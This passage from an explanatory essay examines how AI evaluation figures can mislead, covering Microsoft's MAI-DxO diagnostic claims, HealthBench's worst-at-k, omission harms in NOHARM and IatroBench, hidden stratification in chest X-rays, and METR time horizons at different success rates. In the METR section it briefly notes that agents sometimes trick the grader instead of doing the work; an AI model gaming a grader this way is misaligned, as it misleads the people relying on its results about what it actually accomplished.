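| MAI-DxO with a budget | 79.9% | $2,397 |
| MAI-DxO without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO ensemble | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The costs are estimates for tests and physician visits. The 85.5% comes from the ensemble, which runs several panels independently and has another panel choose the final diagnosis. It is a best-case figure because it comes from the most accurate of several settings. But unlike pass@k, it doesn't depend on a selector that already knows the answer, so a hospital could in principle get the same benefit. The ensemble solved about 11 more cases than the single panel without a budget.

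The announcement is less clear about cost. In the sentence after the 85% claim, King and Nori wrote that MAI-DxO reached correct diagnoses "more cost-effectively than physicians". The ensemble spent about 2.4 times as much per case as the physicians, while the configuration that spent 19% less than the physicians was 79.9% accurate. The claim is defensible if it refers to the cost per *correct* diagnosis, which was about $8,400 for the ensemble and $14,900 for the physicians, but a reader could easily conclude that one system was both 85% accurate and cheaper than a doctor.

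Most of the lead over the physicians also came from OpenAI's o3 model, which was 78.6% accurate with a simple prompt and no panel. Microsoft's ensemble added about 7 percentage points.

### The doctors in the comparison

Microsoft recruited 21 physicians from the US and the UK, 17 in primary care and four hospital generalists, with a median of 12 years' experience. They attempted only the 56 most recent cases, and each completed 36 of them on average, spending about 12 minutes per case. The AI systems tended to do slightly better on those 56 cases than on all 304, so the different set of cases doesn't explain the gap between the physicians and the AI systems. Most of the 56 were also published after the models' training data ended, so memorized answers alone are unlikely to explain the models' performance.

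The restrictions on the physicians are a bigger problem. They could not consult colleagues or use search engines, language models or any other online source of medical information, because the researchers worried that the physicians would find the published cases online. In ordinary practice, a family doctor would refer many of these patients to a specialist. Nori and colleagues acknowledge all this and call their measure of physician performance a first-order approximation. They also ask whether it is fairer to compare such a system with one physician or with a whole hospital team.

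A later version of the study, published in *Science* in October 2026, shows that allowing doctors to use textbooks and web searches reduced the AI system's lead from nearly four times their accuracy to 2.3 times. ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026) gives the system's new accuracy on the NEJM cases as 83.2%, compared with 36.1% for doctors who could use reference materials. Doctors without references got 22%, according to 박's Korean news report, *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (2026). Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) reported that the system was "more than twice as accurate" as general physicians.

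That is still a large lead, but Сизов (2026) points out in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* that specialists or teams of doctors usually handle cases this difficult, and none took part.

### Zebras and horses

Medical students learn to think of horses, not zebras, when they hear hoofbeats, because common diseases are more likely than rare ones. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* raised the question of whether MAI-DxO was good at diagnosing rare diseases but not common ones.

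Nori and colleagues concede that they could not use their benchmark to measure how often the system would diagnose a serious disease in someone who didn't have it. Every patient in the benchmark had a condition worth publishing, and none was healthy or had something harmless.

False alarms could make a system with 85% accuracy on the hard cases almost useless for screening. Suppose one patient in 1,000 has a rare disease, and a system detects it 85% of the time but also wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. For every 1,000 patients, it would raise about 50 false alarms and an average of 0.85 correct ones, so only about one in 60 of the people it flagged would have the disease.

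The *Science* version partly addresses the objection by adding 325 records of patients admitted through an emergency department. ICT&health reports that MAI-DxO diagnosed 80.3% of them correctly and the physicians 46.8%. That is a lead of 33.5 points, compared with 47.1 on the NEJM cases. But these patients were all ill enough to be admitted, so the new cases provide little evidence about false alarms among people who could safely have gone home.

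Microsoft's panel of simulated doctors also seems to help less with these patients. According to Сизов, the panel raised the accuracy of GPT-5.5, a newer model, from 72% to almost 87% on the NEJM cases. On the emergency cases, GPT-5.5 scored about 85% with or without the panel. A hospital that bought the system for the 15-point gain could find that it made no difference to most of its patients.

### HealthBench and the worst of several answers

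OpenAI's HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations, comes with a measure called worst-at-k, which is based on the lowest-scoring of several answers to the same question. OpenAI worked with 262 physicians from 60 countries, who wrote the criteria for grading the answers. A tester calculates the score in four steps:

1. The model answers the same conversation *n* times.
2. A grader scores each answer against the physicians' criteria for that conversation.
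3. The tester takes a group of *k* answers and keeps only the lowest score.
4. The tester averages these lowest scores over all possible groups of *k*, and then over all conversations.

There is no need to go through every group. If the scores in order from lowest to highest are *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, then *s*ᵢ is the lowest in a group when the other *k* − 1 answers all come from the *n* − *i* above it. This gives, for each conversation,

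worst-at-k = sum over *i* of *s*ᵢ × C(*n*−*i*, *k*−1) / C(*n*, *k*)

Suppose a model's five answers to a question score 30, 60, 70, 70 and 70. The average is 60. Worst-at-2 is 51, worst-at-3 is 43 and worst-at-5 is 30, because larger groups of answers are more likely to include the one that scored 30. When grades are only pass or fail, worst-at-k is the same as pass^k, since the lowest grade in a group is a pass only if every answer passes.

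*Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey, reports that worst-case performance on HealthBench was a third lower than average performance, and calls this drop a sign of fragility. It also reports that leading models had doubled their average scores within a year but were still unreliable in emergencies and at asking for missing information. The drop and the doubling together are somewhat more encouraging than the drop alone. If the average score rose from 30% to 60% and the newer model's worst-case score was 40%, its worst answers would typically score higher than the earlier model's average answers.

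A low worst-at-k score doesn't necessarily mean an answer was dangerous, because answers can lose points for harmless omissions. Grading errors also push the score down, since the lowest of several grades is often one where the grader was too harsh.

Worst-at-*k* still averages over conversations, so a model that always scored zero in 1% of conversations and gave perfect answers in the rest would have a worst-at-*k* of 99%, however large *k* was. The measure detects inconsistent answers to the same question, but finding rare questions that a model always gets wrong requires examining each conversation's results separately.

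### Harm from what the advice leaves out

A medical answer can be dangerous even if every sentence in it is accurate. If someone describes a sudden, severe headache, a chatbot might give accurate advice about rest, fluids and painkillers but not mention that the person needs an urgent brain scan. Researchers call this an error of omission, and harmful advice an error of commission.

*First, do NOHARM* (2025) presents a benchmark designed to measure both average accuracy and rare serious errors. It uses electronic consultations, in which primary-care doctors write to specialists for advice. The researchers also scored a "do nothing" option, because inaction can harm patients too. A system that refused to answer would never give bad advice, but the comparison would show how much harm its silence caused.

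*No-Harm-Jury* (2026), a later paper on automated grading, summarizes the NOHARM results. NOHARM has 1,100 tasks across ten specialties, with 12,747 expert annotations. Across 20 language models and four specialized clinical tools, recommendations could have caused severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases. Omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors.

The words "up to" mean that 24.6% was the rate for the worst system. Applying that rate to all 24 systems would be as misleading as applying the best system's score to them. The figure also refers to potential harm. A doctor who received the advice might notice the problem before it harmed the patient.

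The high share of omissions makes that less likely, though. A doctor who checks every sentence of a recommendation can see a wrong dose. To notice a missing test, the doctor has to think of it independently, and primary-care doctors ask for a consultation when they are unsure what to do.

*No-Harm-Jury* cites a study by Draelos and colleagues in which four chatbots gave unsafe responses to between 5% and 13% of 222 questions from patients. These rates are lower than those in NOHARM, but the two tests used different questions and definitions of harm, so the rates don't show that the chatbots were safer than the systems in NOHARM.

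*IatroBench* (2026) scores the two kinds of harm separately for six models, with higher numbers meaning more harm. These are the averages for four of them:

| Model | Harm from omissions | Harm from bad advice |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 0.79 | 0.16 |
| Mistral Large | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.13 | 0.09 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.28 | 0.60 |

Judged only on harmful advice, GPT-5.2 ranked first of the four models and Mistral Large last, but GPT-5.2 left out more than Mistral Large did. Averages also understate how far apart some models are on serious omissions. Llama's average omission score was less than three times Mistral's, but 97.7% of Llama's answers scored 2 or more, compared with 16.7% of Mistral's. The ranking should be treated with some caution because Opus graded all the answers, including its own, and received the best score for omissions.

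Language models also seem to leave things out at an earlier stage of diagnosis. Doctors begin with a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could explain the symptoms, and use tests to narrow it down. In a study by Rao and colleagues, covered in HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026), models were highly accurate on the final diagnosis but worse at producing this list. MAI-DxO's headline figure measures only the final diagnosis.

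Rao and colleagues combined accuracy in five areas of clinical reasoning into one score, the area of a polygon on a chart. The score is meant to penalize a model for uneven performance across areas. On a radar chart with five evenly spaced axes, the polygon's area as a share of the maximum is the average of the products of neighboring scores. A model with 90% in three areas and 20% in two would have an average of 62%, but its polygon would fill 40% of the maximum area if the two weak areas were next to each other and 31% if they weren't. The order of the axes is arbitrary, so readers also need the five separate scores.

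### Collapsed lungs and chest drains

In 2017, researchers released ChestX-ray14, a large public collection of chest X-rays that many teams used to train and test AI systems. The labels came from radiologists' written reports, and nobody had checked them image by image. One label was pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, which happens when air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it by draining the air through a tube called a chest drain.

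The radiologist Lauren Oakden-Rayner found that some of the X-rays labeled as pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) in one image collection were taken after treatment. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019), which she wrote with colleagues, examined how this affected an AI system's accuracy. Most of the X-rays with the pneumothorax label showed a chest drain, which is used to treat the condition. The system did far worse on the ones without a drain than its overall score suggested, and those patients most needed a diagnosis because they had not yet been treated.

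An average detection rate can hide a much lower rate among untreated patients. Suppose 80 of 100 patients with a collapsed lung already have a chest drain. If a system detects 95% of those cases and 60% of the 20 untreated ones, its overall detection rate is 88%, but a hospital using it to find new cases would have a detection rate of only 60%.

The paper calls the problem hidden stratification, meaning that a category contains subgroups that the labels don't distinguish. It found that performance could differ between subgroups because some were rare, had less accurate labels or looked less distinctive, while others contained a misleading clue like the drain. Not every gap matters. The paper found one in X-rays of bones and joints but described it as unlikely to affect patients, because the condition in question, degenerative disease, is rarely urgent or surprising.

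Chest drains later turned out to explain much of another gap, which earlier researchers had found: AI systems detected collapsed lungs better in one sex than in the other. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) noted that the proportion of patients with drains also differed between men and women. When its researchers balanced the data for drains, the difference between the sexes was no longer statistically significant. Someone who had seen only the results by sex might have tried to fix the gap by collecting more X-rays of the disadvantaged group.

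Subgroup scores can mislead for the same reason as overall averages. Suppose a system detects 90% of cases of an easy condition and 60% of cases of a hard one, for men and women alike. If 80% of the men and 50% of the women have the easy condition, and the rest have the hard one, the system will detect 84% of cases in men and 75% in women, a 9-point gap that comes entirely from the mix of conditions.

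*Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (November 2026) avoids this by testing every demographic group on the same mix of findings. It examines newer models that take both images and text, including some with special medical training, and reports that models with good overall accuracy can still fail badly on particular findings. The researchers confirmed their main result on a second collection of images, in which a radiologist had outlined each collapsed lung by hand, so faulty labels are unlikely to explain it. Seven years after the chest-drain paper, the problem persists, and it now affects whole diagnoses as well as subtypes within them.

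Reliable subgroup results also require more data than most test sets contain. If a test set includes only 30 untreated collapsed lungs and a system detects 18 of them, its 60% detection rate has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points.

### From test cases to real patients

The strongest 2026 evidence for the headline averages is an emergency department study that Brodeur, Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues published in *Science* in April. It compared second opinions from an OpenAI model and from physicians on randomly selected patients. The model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases and the physicians in 55%, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026).

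Random selection makes this result more relevant to ordinary care than the result on the NEJM cases. It supports the claim that AI can be more accurate than doctors on average, but the AI's lead was 12 points, about a quarter of MAI-DxO's lead on the NEJM cases. The type of patient is only one possible reason for the smaller lead, because the models and methods also differed. An expert quoted by Medical Brief cautioned that the study "does not demonstrate that AI is safe for routine clinical use".

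Evidence on doctors who use AI is weaker. Yesil Science's *AI helps doctors make slightly better diagnoses* (2026) covers a meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier results) which found that language models improved diagnostic accuracy only a little. The same site's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026) describes a clinical trial in which certified diagnostic software saved doctors time but did not make their diagnoses more accurate.

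A model can beat doctors on its own and still produce these results, because a doctor using it has to decide when to believe it. If the doctor's and the model's errors were independent, the emergency department figures of 55% for the doctor and 67% for the model would mean that at least one of them was right in about 85% of cases. A doctor who always recognized the better answer would reach that 85%, one who picked at random whenever the two disagreed would get 61%, and one who ignored the model would stay at 55%. As with the programs in the coding section, the benefit depends on how well someone can pick out the right answer, but medicine has no unit tests to help with that.

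Clinical trials also need many patients to measure rare failures. Researchers would need about 255 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 55% to 67%. They would need almost 4,700 in each group for the same chance of detecting a fall in missed emergencies from 1% of patients to 0.5%.

Larger studies with real patients are under way. Google and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston published one in *The Lancet* in October 2026, in which Google's diagnostic system AMIE talked to patients while doctors supervised in real time. Microsoft is working with the same hospital to test MAI-DxO in a study the company expects to be the largest of its kind. According to Сизов, patients will receive their usual care, and those who agree will also interact with the system. The researchers will compare its recommendations with the doctors'.

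That design should finally show how often MAI-DxO flags a serious disease in people who turn out not to have one. It can't show directly whether patients would do better if doctors followed the system's advice, because the patients will receive the care their doctors choose.

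## Time horizons and the choice of a success rate

Most benchmarks measure how often a system succeeds on a fixed set of tasks. METR's time horizon instead fixes the success rate, usually at 50% or 80%, and measures how long tasks can get before the system falls below that rate. The result is a length of time, which is easier to picture than a percentage, but it depends heavily on the success rate chosen. Going from 50% to 80% can shorten the horizon from a working day to an hour.

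### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, asks them to complete each task as quickly as they can, and times them. The shortest tasks, such as picking out a certain type of file from a list, take a few seconds, and the longest take about 30 hours.

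The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the times people took in successful attempts. If two attempts took one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. Where METR has no reliable attempts, it uses an expert's estimate. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) puts the share of such tasks at 29% in the 228-task version of the benchmark.

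An AI agent then attempts each task about six times. METR automatically grades each run as a pass or a failure, and people review any run in which the agent may have tricked the grader instead of doing the work.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the agent's results, with human time on one axis and the chance of success on the other. The curve is simplest to write in terms of odds, the chance of success *p* divided by the chance of failure:

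*p* / (1 − *p*) = (h50 / *t*)^*b*

Here *t* is the human time for a task, h50 is the 50% horizon, and *b* measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals h50, the odds are 1, so the agent has an even chance. Solving for *t* gives the horizon at any success rate:

h_p = h50 × ((1 − *p*) / *p*)^(1/*b*)

At 80%, (1 − *p*)/*p* is one quarter, so the 80% horizon is h50 divided by 4^(1/*b*). The flatter the curve, the further apart the two horizons are.

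A time horizon measures task length by how long the task takes a person, not how long the agent works. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks the agents complete. A time horizon also applies only to the kind of task tested. In its note on the limits of the method, METR gives horizons for visual computer use that are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software.

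### From 50% to 99%

Suppose an agent has a horizon of 10 hours at 50% and 1 hour at 80%. Then 4^(1/*b*) is 10, so *b* is about 0.60, and the formula gives the horizon at any other success rate.

| Success rate | Horizon |
|---|---|
| 20% | 100 hours |
| 50% | 10 hours |
| 80% | 1 hour |
| 90% | 16 minutes |
| 95% | 4.5 minutes |
| 98% | 56 seconds |
| 99% | 17 seconds |

A developer could quote the second row and a critic the last row, and both would be describing the same curve. The 10-hour figure is almost irrelevant to work that is worth automating only if the success rate is at least 98%.

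The bottom rows are reliable only if the curve holds that far out. If the 80% horizon were two hours instead of one, the 99% horizon would be about three minutes, ten times as long as in the table. The result also depends on the type of curve. A Weibull curve, which statisticians often use for survival times, can pass through the same points at 50% and 80% but gives about 7 seconds at 99%.

METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, partly because measuring them directly would require many more tasks. These would have to be very short, which makes them hard to design and hard to time people on. According to METR's note, it would need around 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, while the whole benchmark had 228. That requirement matches the 300 clean runs needed to support a 99% claim under the rule of three.

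Faulty tasks also make it hard to measure horizons at high success rates. If mistakes in the instructions or grading made 2% of tasks impossible, a perfect agent would score 98%, and every model would have a 99% horizon of zero regardless of its ability. The same faults would hardly affect the 50% horizon.

Ord has concluded that an AI agent's risk of failing probably falls as a task goes on, because success declines more slowly with task length than a constant risk would imply. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) traces the earlier assumption, that the risk is the same in every minute of a task, to a 2025 analysis by Ord. Under that assumption, an agent with a 10-hour horizon at a 50% success rate would have horizons of 3.2 hours at 80% and 9 minutes at 99%.

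Zhao proves that we can't tell from METR's curves whether an agent's risk of failure rises during a task. If the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon or less, the same curve could come from a rising risk or from a risk that is constant within each task but higher in some tasks than in others. Zhao also gave the small model Qwen3-8B chains of arithmetic with the same first 24 steps, some of which ended there while others went on to step 48. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs on the short chains and 573 of 800 on the long ones. Most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. So even a precise success rate on short tasks may not predict how well an agent will handle the same steps inside a longer task.

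### What an even chance means for one task

A two-hour horizon at 50% could mean that an agent always completes half of all two-hour tasks and never the other half, or that it has an even chance at each of them. METR says the truth is in between and gives the example of the GPT-5 agent, whose 50% horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent always solved a third, never solved a third and was inconsistent on the rest. If each task had six runs, the agent would have solved about 33% of these tasks in every run (pass^6) and about 67% in at least one (pass@6).

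Other models also tend to succeed or fail consistently at a given task. Nguyen and Fithian found that for 83% of the pairings of a model with a task, all the model's runs had the same outcome. They would have expected about 60% if the chance of success depended only on the model and the length of the task.

Much of the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons seems to come from tasks that are unusually hard for their length, rather than from bad luck on particular runs. Zhao cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría of the task length at which an agent has an even chance of succeeding on all of four runs. That length was about 2.3 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. If tasks of the same length were all equally hard for the agent, we would expect it to be about seven times shorter, assuming the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% one.

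A model by Moss, which Zhao also cites, supports this. In it, the 80% horizon changes by about a factor of ten when it is calculated for a task of typical difficulty for its length, instead of averaged over easy and hard tasks. If a manager can recognize the hard tasks in advance, the published 80% horizon is probably too short for the others; if not, the manager has to rely on the average.

### Recent models at 50% and 80%

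In the original study, Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. The ratio was similar for models from later in 2025. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), on the forum LessWrong, lists METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 5.5. For OpenAI's earlier o3, the figures were 1 hour 32 minutes and 20 minutes, a ratio of 4.6.

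On March 3, 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a technique that keeps fitted curves from becoming too extreme. Two days later, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, which already made Cotra's January forecast look too low. The longest 80% horizon METR had measured around that time was about 1 hour 10 minutes. If that figure was also for Opus 4.6, as seems likely, the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon had grown to about ten.

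Someone comparing GPT-5 with Opus 4.6 could report a fivefold improvement at 50% or a threefold one at 80%. But part of the difference may be due to the correction, and the newer measurement is very uncertain. Cotra, who works at METR, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the 50% horizon. If the 80% horizon is held at 1 hour 10 minutes, the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon could be from under 5 to over 50.

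METR cautions that the 80% horizon is not an independent measurement, because the curve has only two adjustable numbers, h50 and *b*, and the results on all the tasks determine both. Better performance on very long tasks can flatten the curve and so lower the 80% horizon. Suppose a new model matches the old one on all but the longest tasks, and solves a few more of those. The fitted 50% horizon might rise from four hours to five while *b* fell from 0.86 to 0.60. The 80% horizon would then fall from 48 minutes to 30.

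By May 2026, the benchmark was running out of hard tasks. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

### Whether both horizons follow the same trend

METR argues that either success rate can be used because both lead to the same forecast. Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon had doubled every 207 days since 2019 and the 80% horizon every 204 days. METR therefore expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend. If they do, a horizon one-fifth as long as the 50% horizon would reach the 50% horizon's current length in about 16 months at that pace.

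The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, since both numbers come from the same two-parameter curves. Nguyen and Fithian describe a version of the method that gives every model the same slope, which Barry tested for METR. It predicts success on unseen tasks better than METR's original version. But with a shared slope, the 80% horizon is always the same fraction of the 50% horizon, so the two must grow at the same rate regardless of the models' results. The better predictions suggest that the slopes differ too little, or the data are too noisy, to estimate each slope well. They don't rule out a gradual widening of the gap between the two horizons. The Princeton reliability study found that reliability improved more slowly than accuracy, although it measured consistency and similar properties rather than task length.

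In their October 2026 reanalysis, Nguyen and Fithian tested another of the method's assumptions, that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. They used results from 26 AI models and allowed the size of that increase to vary. Difficulty was almost flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task was not much harder for the models than a 3-minute one. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

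Their estimates predicted success on unseen groups of tasks better than the shared-slope version on all twelve measures they tried. The estimates changed most for models with 50% horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some moved outside METR's own confidence intervals. Current models have much longer 50% horizons, but GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes falls inside the flat region between 2 and 30 minutes, where success hardly changes with task length. In that region, a small error in the measured success rate can shift the horizon a lot, so a model's 80% horizon can be less certain than its 50% horizon.

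Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. They also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it to minutes, and the rescaled result looked almost identical to METR's chart. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reached a similar conclusion by varying the human times. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would change them by a factor of 2.3. In every variation, the doubling time changed by less than 10%. The trend is evidently much more secure than any single model's horizon, so headlines about one model's horizon rely on the weaker evidence.

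### The November 2026 update

METR replaced its nearly saturated benchmark on November 20, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The new version adds tasks that would take people far longer, as well as more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

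Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report by The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of tasks that models can complete now doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows roughly tenfold per year. At the original paper's seven-month doubling time, it would grow a little over threefold per year. The size of the acceleration depends on which earlier doubling time is used, since Newsroom America gives four months for the earlier plot.

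Faisal's title doesn't include a success rate, so a reader could take it to mean that AI usually completes week-long tasks. METR's best-known figure is the 50% horizon, so the title presumably means that GPT-6 Astra would fail about half the time on such tasks. With an 80% horizon five to ten times shorter, "a week's worth" would become four to eight hours.

Longer tasks also bring back the problem Nguyen and Fithian identified, which is that difficulty could flatten or rise sharply beyond the old benchmark's 30-hour limit. A jump from one week to one month might then be easier or harder than earlier jumps by the same factor, and a straight-line fit wouldn't show which.

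Models did worse on tasks that call for judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America gives no horizon for such tasks, and it's hard to see how a single horizon could cover both these tasks and coding. If a model never produces a useful design, however short the task, there is no task length at which it succeeds half the time.

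### What agents finish inside OpenAI

Two days before METR's update, OpenAI, the company behind GPT-6 Astra, published figures on how coding agents perform on tasks its own researchers give them (*Research acceleration*, 2026). The figures are much lower than a one-week horizon might suggest. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents finished 46% without human help, as Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.

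The 46% average covers very different kinds of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, which involve watching whether a model under development is learning properly. They succeeded at 25% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs finished models. A manager who planned around the average would underestimate agents on the first kind of task and expect almost twice their actual success rate on the second.

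The average also shifts with the mix of tasks, which makes it hard to compare over time. Suppose those were the only two kinds of task. An average of 46% would mean that 39% of the tasks were training-run checks. If researchers grew confident and handed over more of the hard coding, and checks fell to 20% of the tasks, the average would drop to 36% even though the agents were as good as before.

Researchers choose what to delegate, and this can bias the figure in either direction. They may keep back work that they expect an agent to get wrong, which raises the success rate, or they may do the quick, easy tasks themselves, which lowers it. A benchmark doesn't have this problem because every model faces the same tasks. The 46% also includes only "unaided" successes, so it leaves out tasks where an agent needed one correction from a researcher but may still have saved hours.

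These results also come from unusually heavy users. Udinmwen reports that some researchers' agents cost up to $23,000 a day to run. A company that spends far less on each task could get worse results.

In September, an earlier report with the same main title had made a grander claim, that OpenAI had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". This meant a system that can do clearly specified research under human direction, including some tasks that would take an experienced researcher days. That definition doesn't include a success rate. A system could meet it by completing some tasks that take days while failing more than half of those that take two to four hours, so the September announcement and the November data are compatible. But the September announcement is a best-case claim, and the 46% is much more useful to someone deciding how much work to delegate.

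### Naam's case against the forecasts

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues that such data contradict the best-known forecasts. Naam compares 80% horizons from inside OpenAI and Google with horizons predicted from the same models' benchmark results. The predictions convert the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined scale of many benchmarks, into METR-style horizons. The predicted horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's.

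For the original *AI 2027* scenario, the AI Futures Project's forecast of very rapid progress, the ratios are 111 and 114. Naam also estimates that the most capable models on September 1 should have had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies that their actual 80% horizons were about 12 and 9 minutes. Naam adds that OpenAI's horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predict.

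Too low a success rate doesn't explain why the forecasts went wrong, because both sides of Naam's comparison use 80% and the gap is also large at 50%. On a logarithmic scale, the middle of OpenAI's two-to-four-hour range is just under three hours. A logistic curve through 80% at 12 minutes and 46% at that midpoint has a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 10 minutes. METR's one working week is nearly 20 times as long. The internal curve is about as flat as the one for Opus 4.6, with an 80% horizon about a tenth of the 50% one. So agents seem to lose reliability with task length at a similar rate in both settings, but the whole curve for real work is shifted toward shorter tasks.

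The first of three critics' objections listed in Naam's post is that the Epoch index may not be the right basis for estimating time horizons. An error in the conversion would have to be very large to remove the gap, since a factor of 33 is five doublings, or a year and a half of progress even at the recent pace. METR's update also allows a rough check. Thirty-three times 12 minutes is 6.6 hours, which is within the four to eight hours that a one-week horizon at 50% success would imply at 80%.

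Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, in which case data from those two companies would understate the best AI. This objection applies to some extent to the ratios of 133 and 177, which compare the companies' own results with the best models anywhere. It applies much less to the ratios of 33 and 41, which compare like with like. A lead by another developer could therefore explain a factor of about four but leave most of the gap unexplained. Naam complains that Anthropic has not released comparable data, so nobody outside the company can check whether its agents do better at real work.

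The remaining objection is that some real tasks are impossible, which matters more for an 80% horizon than for a 50% one. Researchers sometimes ask for things that nobody could do, for example because the data don't exist. If 15% of delegated tasks were impossible, an agent would need to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. On a curve as flat as the one in the invented case, including the impossible tasks would make the 80% horizon ten times shorter, but the 50% horizon only about 1.8 times shorter. If 20% of tasks were impossible, no agent could have an 80% horizon. METR's benchmark has less of this problem, because people have completed most of its tasks.

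Part of the gap may also come from whose working time METR and OpenAI count. METR times contractors who are new to the code. When Kwa and colleagues compared them with the regular maintainers of METR's own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix the same issues, and the AI agents' results fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. If OpenAI's human hours reflect the pace of its own researchers, a task that takes them 12 minutes might take a contractor between one and four hours. The ratio of 33 would then fall to between 2 and 7.

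That is a rough estimate from a small set of tasks at a different organization. Even if it is right, Naam's shorter horizons are the relevant ones for predicting how much agents will speed up AI research, because the agents save expert researchers' time. The estimate also doesn't affect Naam's point about slow growth, since a fixed conversion factor doesn't change a growth rate. A shift toward harder delegated tasks could hide some of the growth. OpenAI would have to test each new model on the same sample of past tasks to rule that out.

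### Measuring at human reliability

People fail too, so one proposal is to replace fixed percentages with a search for the longest tasks on which an agent is as reliable as a human. An 80% standard can be stricter than what people achieve. In the original study, Kwa and colleagues recorded 558 human attempts at the longer tasks, and 286 (51%) succeeded. For tasks that take seconds, 236 of 249 attempts (95%) succeeded. The 51% probably understates the contractors' ability, since METR says they often failed for reasons unrelated to the task.

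An analysis by Hamilton, which Zhao cites, suggests that human success also declines more slowly with task length than AI success does. An agent could then match people on short tasks and fall behind on long ones. Suppose people succeed at 90% of one-hour tasks and 80% of ten-hour tasks, while the earlier agent has horizons of 1 hour at 80% and 10 hours at 50%. If both follow logistic curves, the agent is as reliable as people only on tasks of up to about two minutes, the length at which both succeed 97% of the time.

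The proposal makes the comparison fairer, but the result depends heavily on the human data. If people succeeded at 80% of one-hour tasks instead of 90%, the same agent's horizon would be an hour instead of two minutes. METR would need to record human failures much more carefully and distinguish people who found a task too hard from those who gave up for other reasons.

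## Whether today's best results predict later ordinary performance

Best-case results may be early signs of what ordinary users will get later. If an AI agent completes a task once in a hundred tries, the task is possible for that kind of system. Later models tend to succeed more often at every task, and developers can train directly on problems that their models sometimes get right. A forecaster could therefore expect the agent's successors to complete the task routinely.

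We can estimate the wait with the invented agent from the previous section, whose horizon is 10 hours at 50% success and 1 hour at 80%. If all its horizons double every 3.6 months, the recent pace, the curve gives these waiting times:

| Chance of success today | Until 50% | Until 80% | Until 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40 months | 52 months | 79 months |
| 10% | 19 months | 31 months | 59 months |
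| 20% | 12 months | 24 months | 52 months |

Going from a 1% to a 50% chance of success takes as long as going from 50% to 99%, since each step multiplies the odds of success by 99. These numbers are illustrative, because METR's data provide little information about the far ends of the curve and the pace may not last. The argument also assumes an agent like B in the earlier example, which has some chance at every task, rather than one like A, which always fails the same ones.

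### From 100 samples to one on HumanEval

In July 2021, Codex scored 70.2% with 100 samples per problem. OpenAI reported 67.0% for GPT-4 with a single attempt in March 2023, and Microsoft researchers with access to an early version of the model measured 82% the same month. Anthropic reported 71.2% for Claude 2 that July. Single attempts therefore passed Codex's 100-sample score after 20 months if one accepts the Microsoft researchers' figure for GPT-4, or 24 months if one accepts OpenAI's.

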